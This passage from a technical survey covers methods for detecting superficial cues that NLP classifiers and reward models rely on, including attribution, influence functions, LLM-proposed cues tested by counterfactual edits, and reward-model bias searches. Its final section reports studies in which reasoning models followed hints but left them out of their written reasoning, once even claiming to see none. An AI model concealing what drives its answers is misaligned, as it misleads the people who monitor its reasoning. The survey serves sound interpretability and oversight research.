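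Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did test attribution against known answers, but they used GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, and scored features of its activations instead of words. They compared pairs of texts that differed only in whether a piece of sentiment was present. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at locating inserted sentiment and 0.520 at locating deleted sentiment. The low score for deletions matters because a cue can be the absence of a word. If a model takes the lack of a negation word as a sign of entailment, for example, there is no word to highlight.

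### When the user does not know the cue

In all the planted-cue tests so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't know the cue in advance. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photos of dogs. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to images of other classes made the model assign more than 85 percent of them to the cue's class. The figure was below 10 percent for the normal models they trained for comparison.

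The researchers tested three families of explanation. Feature attribution highlights parts of the image. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "stripe". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, all three could reveal reliance on the hospital tag or the stripe, but feature attribution and concept activation worked poorly for the blur. Concept activation fails when the user doesn't know the cue, because a user who has not thought of hospital tags won't define a concept for them.

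Feature attribution also highlighted the tag when models ignored it. The researchers compared the highlights with an ideal explanation that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For the dog photos, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on models that relied on the tag and 0.77 on normal models that ignored it. The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76, so its highlights matched the ideal explanation slightly better when the model wasn't using the tag. These methods may highlight a tag that stands out in an image whether or not the model uses it.

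Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers had warned some participants about possible cues. For the models that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. Among participants who had not been warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, so people became less confident in the model but did not reject it. Even among those who had been warned, only concept activation lowered the median to 2.

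Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information that people fail to see. They replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Given highlights from integrated gradients, the classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time on a data set of simple 3D shapes. It was this accurate even on images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class it was tied to, where people could see nothing unusual. On a second data set, accuracy with highlights was 72 to 83 percent.

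The reply shows that the information exists, but it does not give the user a way to extract it. The classifier learned from 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the cue in question. Someone with a single model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such training set. The classifier's output also doesn't identify the cue. Both studies used images, and the task may be somewhat easier with text, because a suspicious word is easier to name than a slight change in a heat map.

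### From single texts to a general cue

A single explanation can only show a cue that occurs in the text being explained, so someone who reads highlights for ten film reviews may not come across one that contains a rating. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, therefore add up word scores over a whole data set. They base the scores on BERT's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model uses each word when it forms the summary it classifies, and lower the scores of rare words.

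Most words at the top of such a list are legitimate, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt" for film reviews. To find the superficial ones, the researchers run the same model on a second data set for the same task, such as restaurant reviews, and look for words that matter much more on the first. "Good" should matter on both, and "Spielberg" only for films. This comparison would wrongly flag words like "delicious", which are legitimate but seldom occur outside restaurant reviews. A third step replaces each remaining word with similar ones and keeps the word on the list only if the model's accuracy changes enough. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

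Three crowd workers judged whether each word really determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. If not, it counted as a superficial cue. The table gives the share of superficial cues among the top 50 words after each step.

| Data set | Word scores alone | After comparing data sets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
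| Kitchen-product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring words with integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar final results for films and restaurants. In another test, the model had to tell surgeons from physicians in biographies, using data adjusted to make gender a strong cue. The top 50 words included 9 of the 12 gendered words listed in advance.

The comparison only works if the second data set lacks the cue. If MNLI were compared with SNLI, the method would probably treat "never" as legitimate, because crowd workers wrote both data sets in the same way. The method also handles only single words, although Wang and colleagues suggest adding up scores over longer phrases.

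*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) searches for phrases directly. It collects word sequences that are frequent in the training data and strongly associated with one of the model's predictions, then places each sequence in other contexts where the model is undecided. If the prediction stays the same, the researchers conclude that the phrase causes it. One sentiment classifier predicted "negative" whenever a text contained "because he's", which expresses no sentiment. On one data set, the method found every cue that the researchers had planted. Because it searches for recurring phrases, it will miss cues such as word overlap.

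### Ranking training examples

To find such cues, it can help to look at the training examples behind a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. In the version used by Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, the influence of training example i on a prediction is

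∇L(prediction) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example i).

Here L is the loss, the error that training reduces, and the gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. The gradient for example i describes how that example pushes on the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The final product measures how much that movement would affect the prediction. A positive result means the model would be less confident in its answer without the example.

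The mathematics behind these influence estimates is exact only for models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining. They removed the 10 percent of training examples with the most positive influence on a test prediction. On average, confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6 percent in NLI and 6.0 percent in sentiment analysis. Removing random examples changed it by +0.1 and −1.7 percent, respectively. The estimates are therefore usable but slow to compute, taking about ten minutes per prediction on a graphics card with 10,000 training examples.

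One of the pairs they examined has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly answered "entailment", but the training examples that most supported this answer did not involve passive sentences. One had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". They resembled the test pair only in that the premise and hypothesis shared words. Highlighting words in the test pair would not have revealed this.

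Han and colleagues also measured this pattern by fitting a curve to the word overlap of training examples at each level of influence. A strongly U-shaped curve means that the examples with the most influence, for or against the prediction, have especially high overlap. The curvature averaged about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI pairs. Among HANS pairs, however, it was practically the same whether or not the model predicted entailment. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so influential examples may have high overlap simply because they resemble the test pair. The researchers treat a cue's presence in the influential examples as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

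*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that finds influential training examples and then highlights the words that made them influential. Highlighting words in a HANS test pair can't reveal that a model relies on word overlap, because every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. In training examples, the premise and hypothesis share only some words, so highlights on the shared words suggest that the model relies on overlap. The top-ranked word was a shared one in 72 to 81 percent of cases when the researchers chose training examples by their similarity to the test pair, but in only about 40 percent when they chose them by influence. Picking words at random gave 17 percent.

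The method also identified cues that nobody had reported. In a classifier of toxic tweets, these were "!", "you" and "is". Masking "is" changed 12.5 percent of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8 percent for a random word. In a model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When the researchers changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23 percent of the answers changed.

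Nine graduate students then tried to identify planted cues in a film-review classifier, knowing only that the cues were words associated with positive or negative reviews. With influential training reviews alone, they identified 3.7 percent of the cues, and most gave up early. They found 31.6 percent with integrated gradients and 47.0 percent with the combined method, so even with the best of the three tools, these experienced users missed more than half. They also saw reviews that the model had misclassified because of the cue, which may not be available in practice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues regard the need for such examples as the main weakness of their approach. The study is tiny, and the students could also try out their own inputs on the model, but it is the closest text counterpart to the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

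Rare cues may be harder to find. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied the same idea to photos, adding a colored patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. The highlights concentrated more on the patch as the share of images containing it increased.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some failures of word scores are unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that had seemed to be strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a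 feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

The problem arises even in a model f with only one feature, where the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of the values f takes in between. If f rises from 0 to 1 early on and is flat around the input, the score is 1, although changing the feature slightly has no effect. If f rises from 0 and then falls steeply back to 0 at the input, the score is 0, although a slight change has a large effect.

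Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for any rich enough class of models, including ordinary neural networks. For every score and every way the model might behave near the input, some model has both. In the worst case, using the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature is no better than flipping a coin, because the share of sensitive models correctly identified can't be higher than the share of insensitive models wrongly labeled sensitive.

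The theorem describes worst cases, which real models are not, and the results on planted tokens show that attribution can work. The theorem also concerns features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover whether a word is present or absent. But the researchers found the same problem in practice on eight data sets of tables and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying the features that trained networks were sensitive to. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did better on tables but not on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if some of their features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together.

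The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes to the input, because the gradient measures exactly their effect. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a change of interest, making it to the input many times and recording what the model does.

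## Proposing cues automatically and testing them by editing text

Changing a feature of a text and recording what the model does directly tests whether the model relies on that feature, but someone first has to choose the feature and write the changed texts. Language models can do both jobs cheaply, and methods that use them this way have multiplied since 2025. One language model reads examples and proposes candidate cues, and statistical tests discard most of them. A language model then makes counterfactual edits, which are minimal rewrites meant to add or remove one cue and change nothing else. If the edits change the output of the model under study, that model relies on the cue, provided nothing else in the text changed.

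### Writing each cue as a line of code

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, runs the whole process without human annotators. On MNLI it starts from 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch that recur in the texts but are not needed for the task. It does not see the labels, so it cannot tailor the patterns to them. For each pattern, it also writes a line of Python code that comes out true or false for any pair of sentences. The line for long hypotheses amounts to

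words in hypothesis > 1.5 × words in premise.

A computer can quickly run such a line on every training example and later use it to check whether an edit has removed the cue. Asking a language model whether a cue is present would be less reliable. In a test with artificial cues, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, agreed with the exact answer 99.5 percent of the time for simple patterns, but only 84.8 percent for patterns that combined several conditions.

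The code does not always match GPT-4o's description of the pattern, so Qwen3-32B checks the code's results on the original batch and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. On MNLI, the first step produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the system dropped duplicates and code it could not repair.

The 172 candidate cues and three labels make 516 combinations. For each one, UNMASK counts how often the cue and the label occur together and applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how probable an association at least this strong would be if the two were unrelated. Unlike the z-statistic, this test remains accurate when a cue is rare. The system runs the test on 70 percent of the examples, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a minimum odds ratio of 1.5, and repeats it on the other 30 percent. It drops any cue that occurs in more than 90 percent of a label's examples, because such a cue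 may be part of what the label means. From the remaining cues, it picks ten that are strong, common and different from one another.

Coincidental patterns can still pass all of these steps. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same steps to RewardBench2, they found that in one part of the benchmark, answers naming a Harry Potter house were more likely to be the better ones, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attributed this to the topics of the questions. We can find out whether a model has learned such a pattern only by testing the model.

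### Removing the cue from real examples

Before editing any text, UNMASK checks examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as neutral hypotheses that contain "never". A model that relies on the word should predict "contradiction" for these more often than for examples without it. All ten MNLI cues passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. The screen is easy to run, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model relies on the cue, because hypotheses with "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways too.

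GPT-4o therefore rewrites examples that contain the cue. The line of code must evaluate to false for the new version, and the correct label must stay the same. Qwen3-32B checks the second condition by labeling the new pair without being shown the intended answer. If its label is different, GPT-4o gets that feedback and tries again. The two models come from different developers, which makes it less likely that Qwen3-32B will repeat GPT-4o's mistakes.

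One of the original pairs is about Nepal. The premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis claims that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited hypothesis, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The edit preserves the contradiction and removes "neither" and "no one", but "cannot" is also a negation. The edit still counts as a success because the code's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" and "can't" alike, this edit left part of the cue in place, and the test will understate how much BERT relies on negation.

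The system then compares the probability that the model gives the cue's label y before and after the edit:

Δp = average of [P(y | edited pair) − P(y | original pair)].

If the cue was pushing the model toward y, removing it makes Δp negative. UNMASK confirms a cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1 percent level. The t-test divides the average change by its standard error, so the drop must be consistent across pairs as well as large. The table shows BERT's drop for seven of the ten MNLI cues.

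| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| More than half of the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
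| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

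The verdicts were the same in all three training runs. Many of the nine cues confirmed on BERT are related. Three are versions of word overlap, and five involve negation or absolute words.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Ravuru and Srivastava use the cue with the odds ratio of 10.01 as an example of strong correlation without reliance, but it is a poor example because their data show only that reliance was not confirmed. The average drop for BERT was 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed. The cue failed because the researchers had only 27 edited pairs, enough to detect an effect of that size at most about a third of the time. Relative to how much the changes varied from pair to pair, the effect in one of the BERT runs was slightly larger than the effect of negation words, which passed easily with 421 pairs. This problem will recur because a cue can have a very high odds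 ratio and still be too rare to provide many examples to edit.

The cue in the fifth row is a better case. RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed when GPT-4o removed it, although there were 78 pairs. Both models received the same edits, so if the edits had inadvertently changed the right answers, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too. The contrast is therefore good evidence that BERT relies on something RoBERTa does not use.

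Where both models react, it is harder to rule out that the edits changed the right answer. A reviewer with graduate-level training checked 100 accepted edits and found that 49 of 50 online comments kept the correct label, but only 45 of 50 NLI pairs did. In the other five pairs, the edit had softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If a tenth of all edits did this, a perfect model that ignored the cue could show an average drop of up to 10 points. That is a worst case, because the reviewer considered all five pairs borderline, and for word overlap HANS also provides independent evidence. Still, a few bad edits could have produced much of a drop of 7 or 8 points.

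The third difficulty is that when a pair contains several of the ten cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. The edit to the Nepal pair removed four, and the resulting change in probability counted toward each of them. A cue that has no effect could therefore pass the test because it often occurs alongside one that does. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each Δp is an upper bound on what the cue contributes by itself.

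All ten cues that UNMASK selected on CivilComments, a data set of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, passed when the edits removed them jointly. A stricter test separated the cues by requiring GPT-4o to remove one and keep the others. On BERT, nine still passed, but interjections failed despite a 24-point drop in the joint test.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

CivilComments also shows that a language model can find cues that word counts miss. People have marked the dataset's comments for mentions of eight demographic groups, because classifiers trained on them tend to treat such mentions as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK had no access to these marks, but six of its ten cues contain words for the groups. Together, these cues cover Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people, white people and LGBTQ people, but not men or women. The ten words with the highest PMI are all insults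 and cover none of the groups.

This is probably because insults predict toxicity far better than any single identity term, so a ranking by strength fills up with insults before it reaches "Muslim". GPT-4o instead put several words for related groups into one pattern, so their occurrences added up. Removing the identity cues lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points on BERT, and by about as much on RoBERTa. However, cues were removed together, so these figures may include the effect of an insult in the same comment.

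The largest drop, 67 points, followed the removal of words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Few people would call these a superficial cue for toxicity. UNMASK treats them as one because GPT-4o proposed them, and nothing later in the process asks whether a pattern is a legitimate reason for the label. (On film reviews, by contrast, the edits confirmed none of the sentiment words among the candidates.)

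Another way to judge the list is to test whether a model improves when the cues no longer help it predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava used their lines of code to select training comments in which each cue was equally common under both labels, and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and demographic group the model handles worst, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. This is slightly above the 70.1 percent that earlier researchers reached using human-annotated groups. The same retraining with high-PMI words that had passed UNMASK's statistical tests gave 68.2 percent. With another debiasing method, however, the plain PMI words did better than UNMASK's cues (69.3 versus 66.0 percent), so the advantage depends on the debiasing method.

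### Searching for what a reward model wrongly likes

A line of code can count words and headings but cannot recognize flattery or an invented quotation. For these, the candidate has to be a description in ordinary language. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for such descriptions in reward models, where earlier audits mostly started from a fixed list. (A recent example of such an audit is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who measured length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and the style of particular models in five reward models.)

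Reward models pose a problem that classifiers do not. An NLI pair has a correct label, which an edit can preserve, but an answer from a chatbot has no correct score. If a reward model gives more points to an answer with a worked example, it may simply be right. Wang and colleagues therefore bring in a second opinion, from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an attribute A and pairs of answers that differ only in A, they define

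R(A) = average of [reward with A − reward without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A, counting ties as half.

An attribute A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors the attribute and the judge does not. This definition makes a systematic search possible, but it excludes any preference that the reward model and the judge share, however superficial.

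The search starts with 20 topics that the researchers wrote by hand, such as how-to guides and questions about events that never happened. For each topic, language models write user questions, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then compares answers to the same question and proposes attributes that go with a high score. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them to this model, so that the high-scoring answers look bad and it is more likely to propose undesirable attributes. They also don't mention reward models, because that might prompt it to list biases described in its training data.

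The 64 most distinct proposals enter an evolutionary search, which works in rounds:

1. A language model rewrites answers so that they have the attribute, changing as little as possible.
2. The reward model and the judge compare the new answers with the originals, which gives R(A) and J(A).
3. The search keeps the attributes with the best combinations of a high R(A) and a low J(A).
4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the next round tests them alongside the survivors.

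After five rounds covering 320 attributes per topic, the researchers test the selected attributes on new questions. They now use three rewriting models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because each may introduce its own unintended changes. They also remove duplicates and attributes that people would not mind.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test on unseen questions, and ten passed. A candidate passed if the reward model's preference for it and the judge's dislike of it were both significant with at least two of the three rewriters.

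### Triple spaces and invented quotations

On questions about politics, Skywork-V2-8B tended to score an answer higher when it had three spaces between words instead of one. Nobody listing candidate cues by hand would have included this one, and none of the sampled answers had such spacing. The search found it by starting from a typo in one of them.

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
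| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model also disliked the first two attributes, so they are not biases. They survived because the judge disliked them so much, and the reward model turned out to reward one of their variations. A method that tested each proposal once and threw out the failures would have stopped at the typo. The figures for each round come from a few dozen questions at most, so the decline from 0.91 to 0.41 may not mean much. The preference also appeared in most of the other topics that call for plain conversational text.

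The comparison with a simpler search supports the same conclusion. With the number of attributes held at 320, five rounds found more and stronger biases than three, and three did better than one. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the ranking could change with more runs.

The second, more worrying discovery was that the reward model favored false details in answers to questions about plausible but made-up events. One candidate cue was a brief quotation from a named official, without a source. For example, one original answer stated only that the model could not provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewritten answer added that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had called the story false. The researchers suspected that the quotation was a special case of something broader, so they also tested adding any specific, false details that are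 not obviously wrong. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the altered answer in only 16 percent of pairs. Skywork-V2-8B is a standard type of reward model in which an answer that scores d higher than another is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 93 percent for a difference of 2.52.

The search had found a real problem, but its description was too narrow. Fixing only the unsourced quotations would have left most of the preference for invented detail in place. A description based on a wide mix of questions can also miss preferences that appear on particular kinds of question. On such a mix, Skywork-V2-8B preferred only one of seven formatting features, bold type, but on questions asking for a how-to guide it also strongly preferred lists.

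### What else an edit changes

Wang and colleagues usually compared an original answer with a rewritten one. Few of the originals had the attribute, so they saved money by only adding it. But the language model that rewrote the answer may also have smoothed the grammar or shifted the tone. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, shows that such unintended changes happen. GPT-4o was good at turning negative film reviews into positive ones, but turning the positive versions back into negative ones did not restore the original distribution of rewards, as it should have if only sentiment had changed.

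*RATE* corrects for this by comparing a review that GPT-4o has rewritten once with one that it has rewritten twice, instead of with the original. Both reviews then contain changes introduced by rewriting, so they differ mainly in sentiment. This works to the extent that the unwanted changes are the same in both. If adding praise always makes a review longer and removing it always makes the review shorter, rewriting twice does not help, because length still correlates with sentiment.

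One can also tell the editing model what to hold constant. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) starts from a diagram of which concepts in a text influence which others, and uses it to identify confounders, the concepts that would distort the comparison if they changed too. The prompt then instructs the editing model to change one concept and keep the confounders fixed. This requires knowing the confounders in advance, which is seldom possible when the cue is unexpected.

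*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a baseline that needs no such knowledge, which is how far harmless changes of wording move the output. If the edit for a cue lowers a probability by 8 points and harmless rewording lowers it by 5, most of the apparent effect has nothing to do with the cue. UNMASK has no such baseline. This matters most for word overlap, which has the largest effects on MNLI, because leaving a pair with only two shared words often means rewriting much of it. Wang and colleagues' three rewriters partly guard against the quirks of a single model, but not against a change that any rewriter would have to make.

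### Testing in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each candidate description of a behavior that might explain why a reward model scores one answer to a question higher than another. A language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, adding the behavior should raise the reward and removing it should lower it.

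One of their examples shows why the second edit is useful. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that begin with a direct reply. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings. When the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also corrected the answer, so the rise could be a reward for accuracy. In the higher-scoring answer, the rewriter moved the direct reply to the end and kept the facts, and the reward fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This change is smaller but much better evidence for the explanation. Two language models had rated the quality of such edits above 9 out of 10 on average, so high ratings do not guarantee that an edit changes only one thing.

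He and colleagues also use the results to train the model that proposes explanations. They fine-tune a small language model on explanations by GPT-4o, then train it to prefer descriptions that passed both tests over those that did not. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed both tests, on 300 new pairs of answers for each reward model.

| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Trained explainers |
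|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21 | 36 | 44–48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 23 | 35 | 38–41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 43–45 |

Training helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail. The tests are also easy to pass, since the reward only has to move in the right direction, by any amount. If the edits only moved the reward at random, an explanation would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues' averages over many questions are more demanding in this respect.

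To find biases, He and colleagues keep the explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human preferences. For RM-Mistral-7B, they found six biases using 50 pairs of answers: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, mentioning side topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two are nearly opposites. A reward model could score both highly if each makes an answer look more expert, but 50 pairs are not enough to establish when it scores each one higher.

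The researchers then added these features to bad answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the good ones. Its score on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so knowing the biases can account for only 2.5 points of the gain. For the small Skywork model, the difference was 0.4 points.

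### Cues that nobody proposes

These tests can reject false candidates, but they can't recover a true cue that is missing from the list. The list's completeness depends on the model that writes it. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their search on the same MNLI pairs with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in place of GPT-4o. The 597 candidates from gpt-oss-120b included nine of the original ten cues, and it also found word overlap, negation and length. But its final ten left out two of the cues that combine a condition on the premise with one on the hypothesis. Word statistics also miss cues of this kind.

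The candidate cues are also limited to what a line of code can express. UNMASK tried 95 patterns on the part of RewardBench2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and none separated good answers from bad ones. This could happen because there is no superficial cue there, or because there is one that code can't capture, such as topic or style.

Wang and colleagues tested their proposal step by planting three biases in a reward model's scores. They changed the scores to favor answers that began with "Sure" or a similar word, contained headings, or contained lists, and added random noise. The language model that proposes cues often proposed the "Sure" bias even when the noise made it nearly undetectable in the scores. Wang and colleagues infer that the proposals do not depend strictly on what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. All three biases are well known,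 so a language model may suggest them whatever the data look like. Planting an unusual bias, such as one toward triple spaces, would be a harder test.

The same experiment showed that the step works best when a fair number of the sampled answers have the attribute and a fair number lack it. Each estimate comes from only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that compares answers cannot detect a feature that none of them has. Mutation can find such features, as it did in going from the typo to the triple spaces, but only by luck. Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no candidate for the final test, but the researchers do not conclude that the reward model has no biases on those topics.

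Researchers can use the model under study to help propose cues. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) find the moments in a recording that most affect a classifier's output, then have language models describe only those moments. This method exposed three of four shortcuts that their classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to detect applause. For the fourth, using wind to detect birds, it yielded only "continuous sound".

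Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use no list of attributes. They use the reward model's scores to steer a language model, as it writes, toward answers that the reward model misjudges. This search can find failures that no one would have thought to describe, but someone still has to work out what the misjudged answers have in common.

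## Cues that a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text named every feature of the input that affected the answer, we could find the model's cues by reading it. This would work only for models that generate text, because a classifier like BERT outputs only a label.

### Hints that go unmentioned

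In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long outdated, mentioned the cues that influenced their answers. The prompts contained multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with reasons that did not mention the pattern. When the prompt instead suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

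In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model used a hint but wrote that it saw none in the question.

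*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, drawn from 12 open reasoning models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88 percent of these answers. In 55 percent, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. The rates varied so much between models and types of hint that no single figure describes reasoning models in general.

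*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right, since an account can leave something out and still be true. But someone looking for an unknown cue needs the reasoning to mention it. These experiments also can't help find unknown cues, because the researchers wrote the hints themselves.

### Searching for unmentioned cues

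In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for cues that affect a model's decisions but that its reasoning does not cite as a reason. They call these "unverbalized biases", without implying that every such effect is illegitimate. They gave seven models three yes-or-no tasks: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student to a university (1,500 synthetic applications). The models were general-purpose and had not been fine-tuned for these tasks, but the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it would work the same way on a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning.

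1. A clustering algorithm sorts the applications for a task into ten groups of similar texts, and the researchers take three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes features that might sway a biased human evaluator. It does not see the tested model's answers. For each feature, it writes one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it.
3. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to write two versions of an application. GPT-5.2 rates a sample of the pairs, and the researchers drop features whose edits change too much else.
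4. The tested model answers the original applications. A feature drops out if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of the answers.
5. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 applications, and on more at each later stage.
6. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. A feature drops out if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of these cases. The others go on to a significance test.

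The third step removed 42 percent of the candidates. One of these was résumé length, because GPT-4.1-mini could not lengthen a résumé without also adding qualifications.

A feature counts as cited only if it appears in the reasoning as a consideration, even one dismissed as "not a factor". Merely repeating the feature does not count. GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. It more often marked an uncited feature as cited than missed a cited one, so the method probably discards some real findings.

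### Counting the decisions that flip

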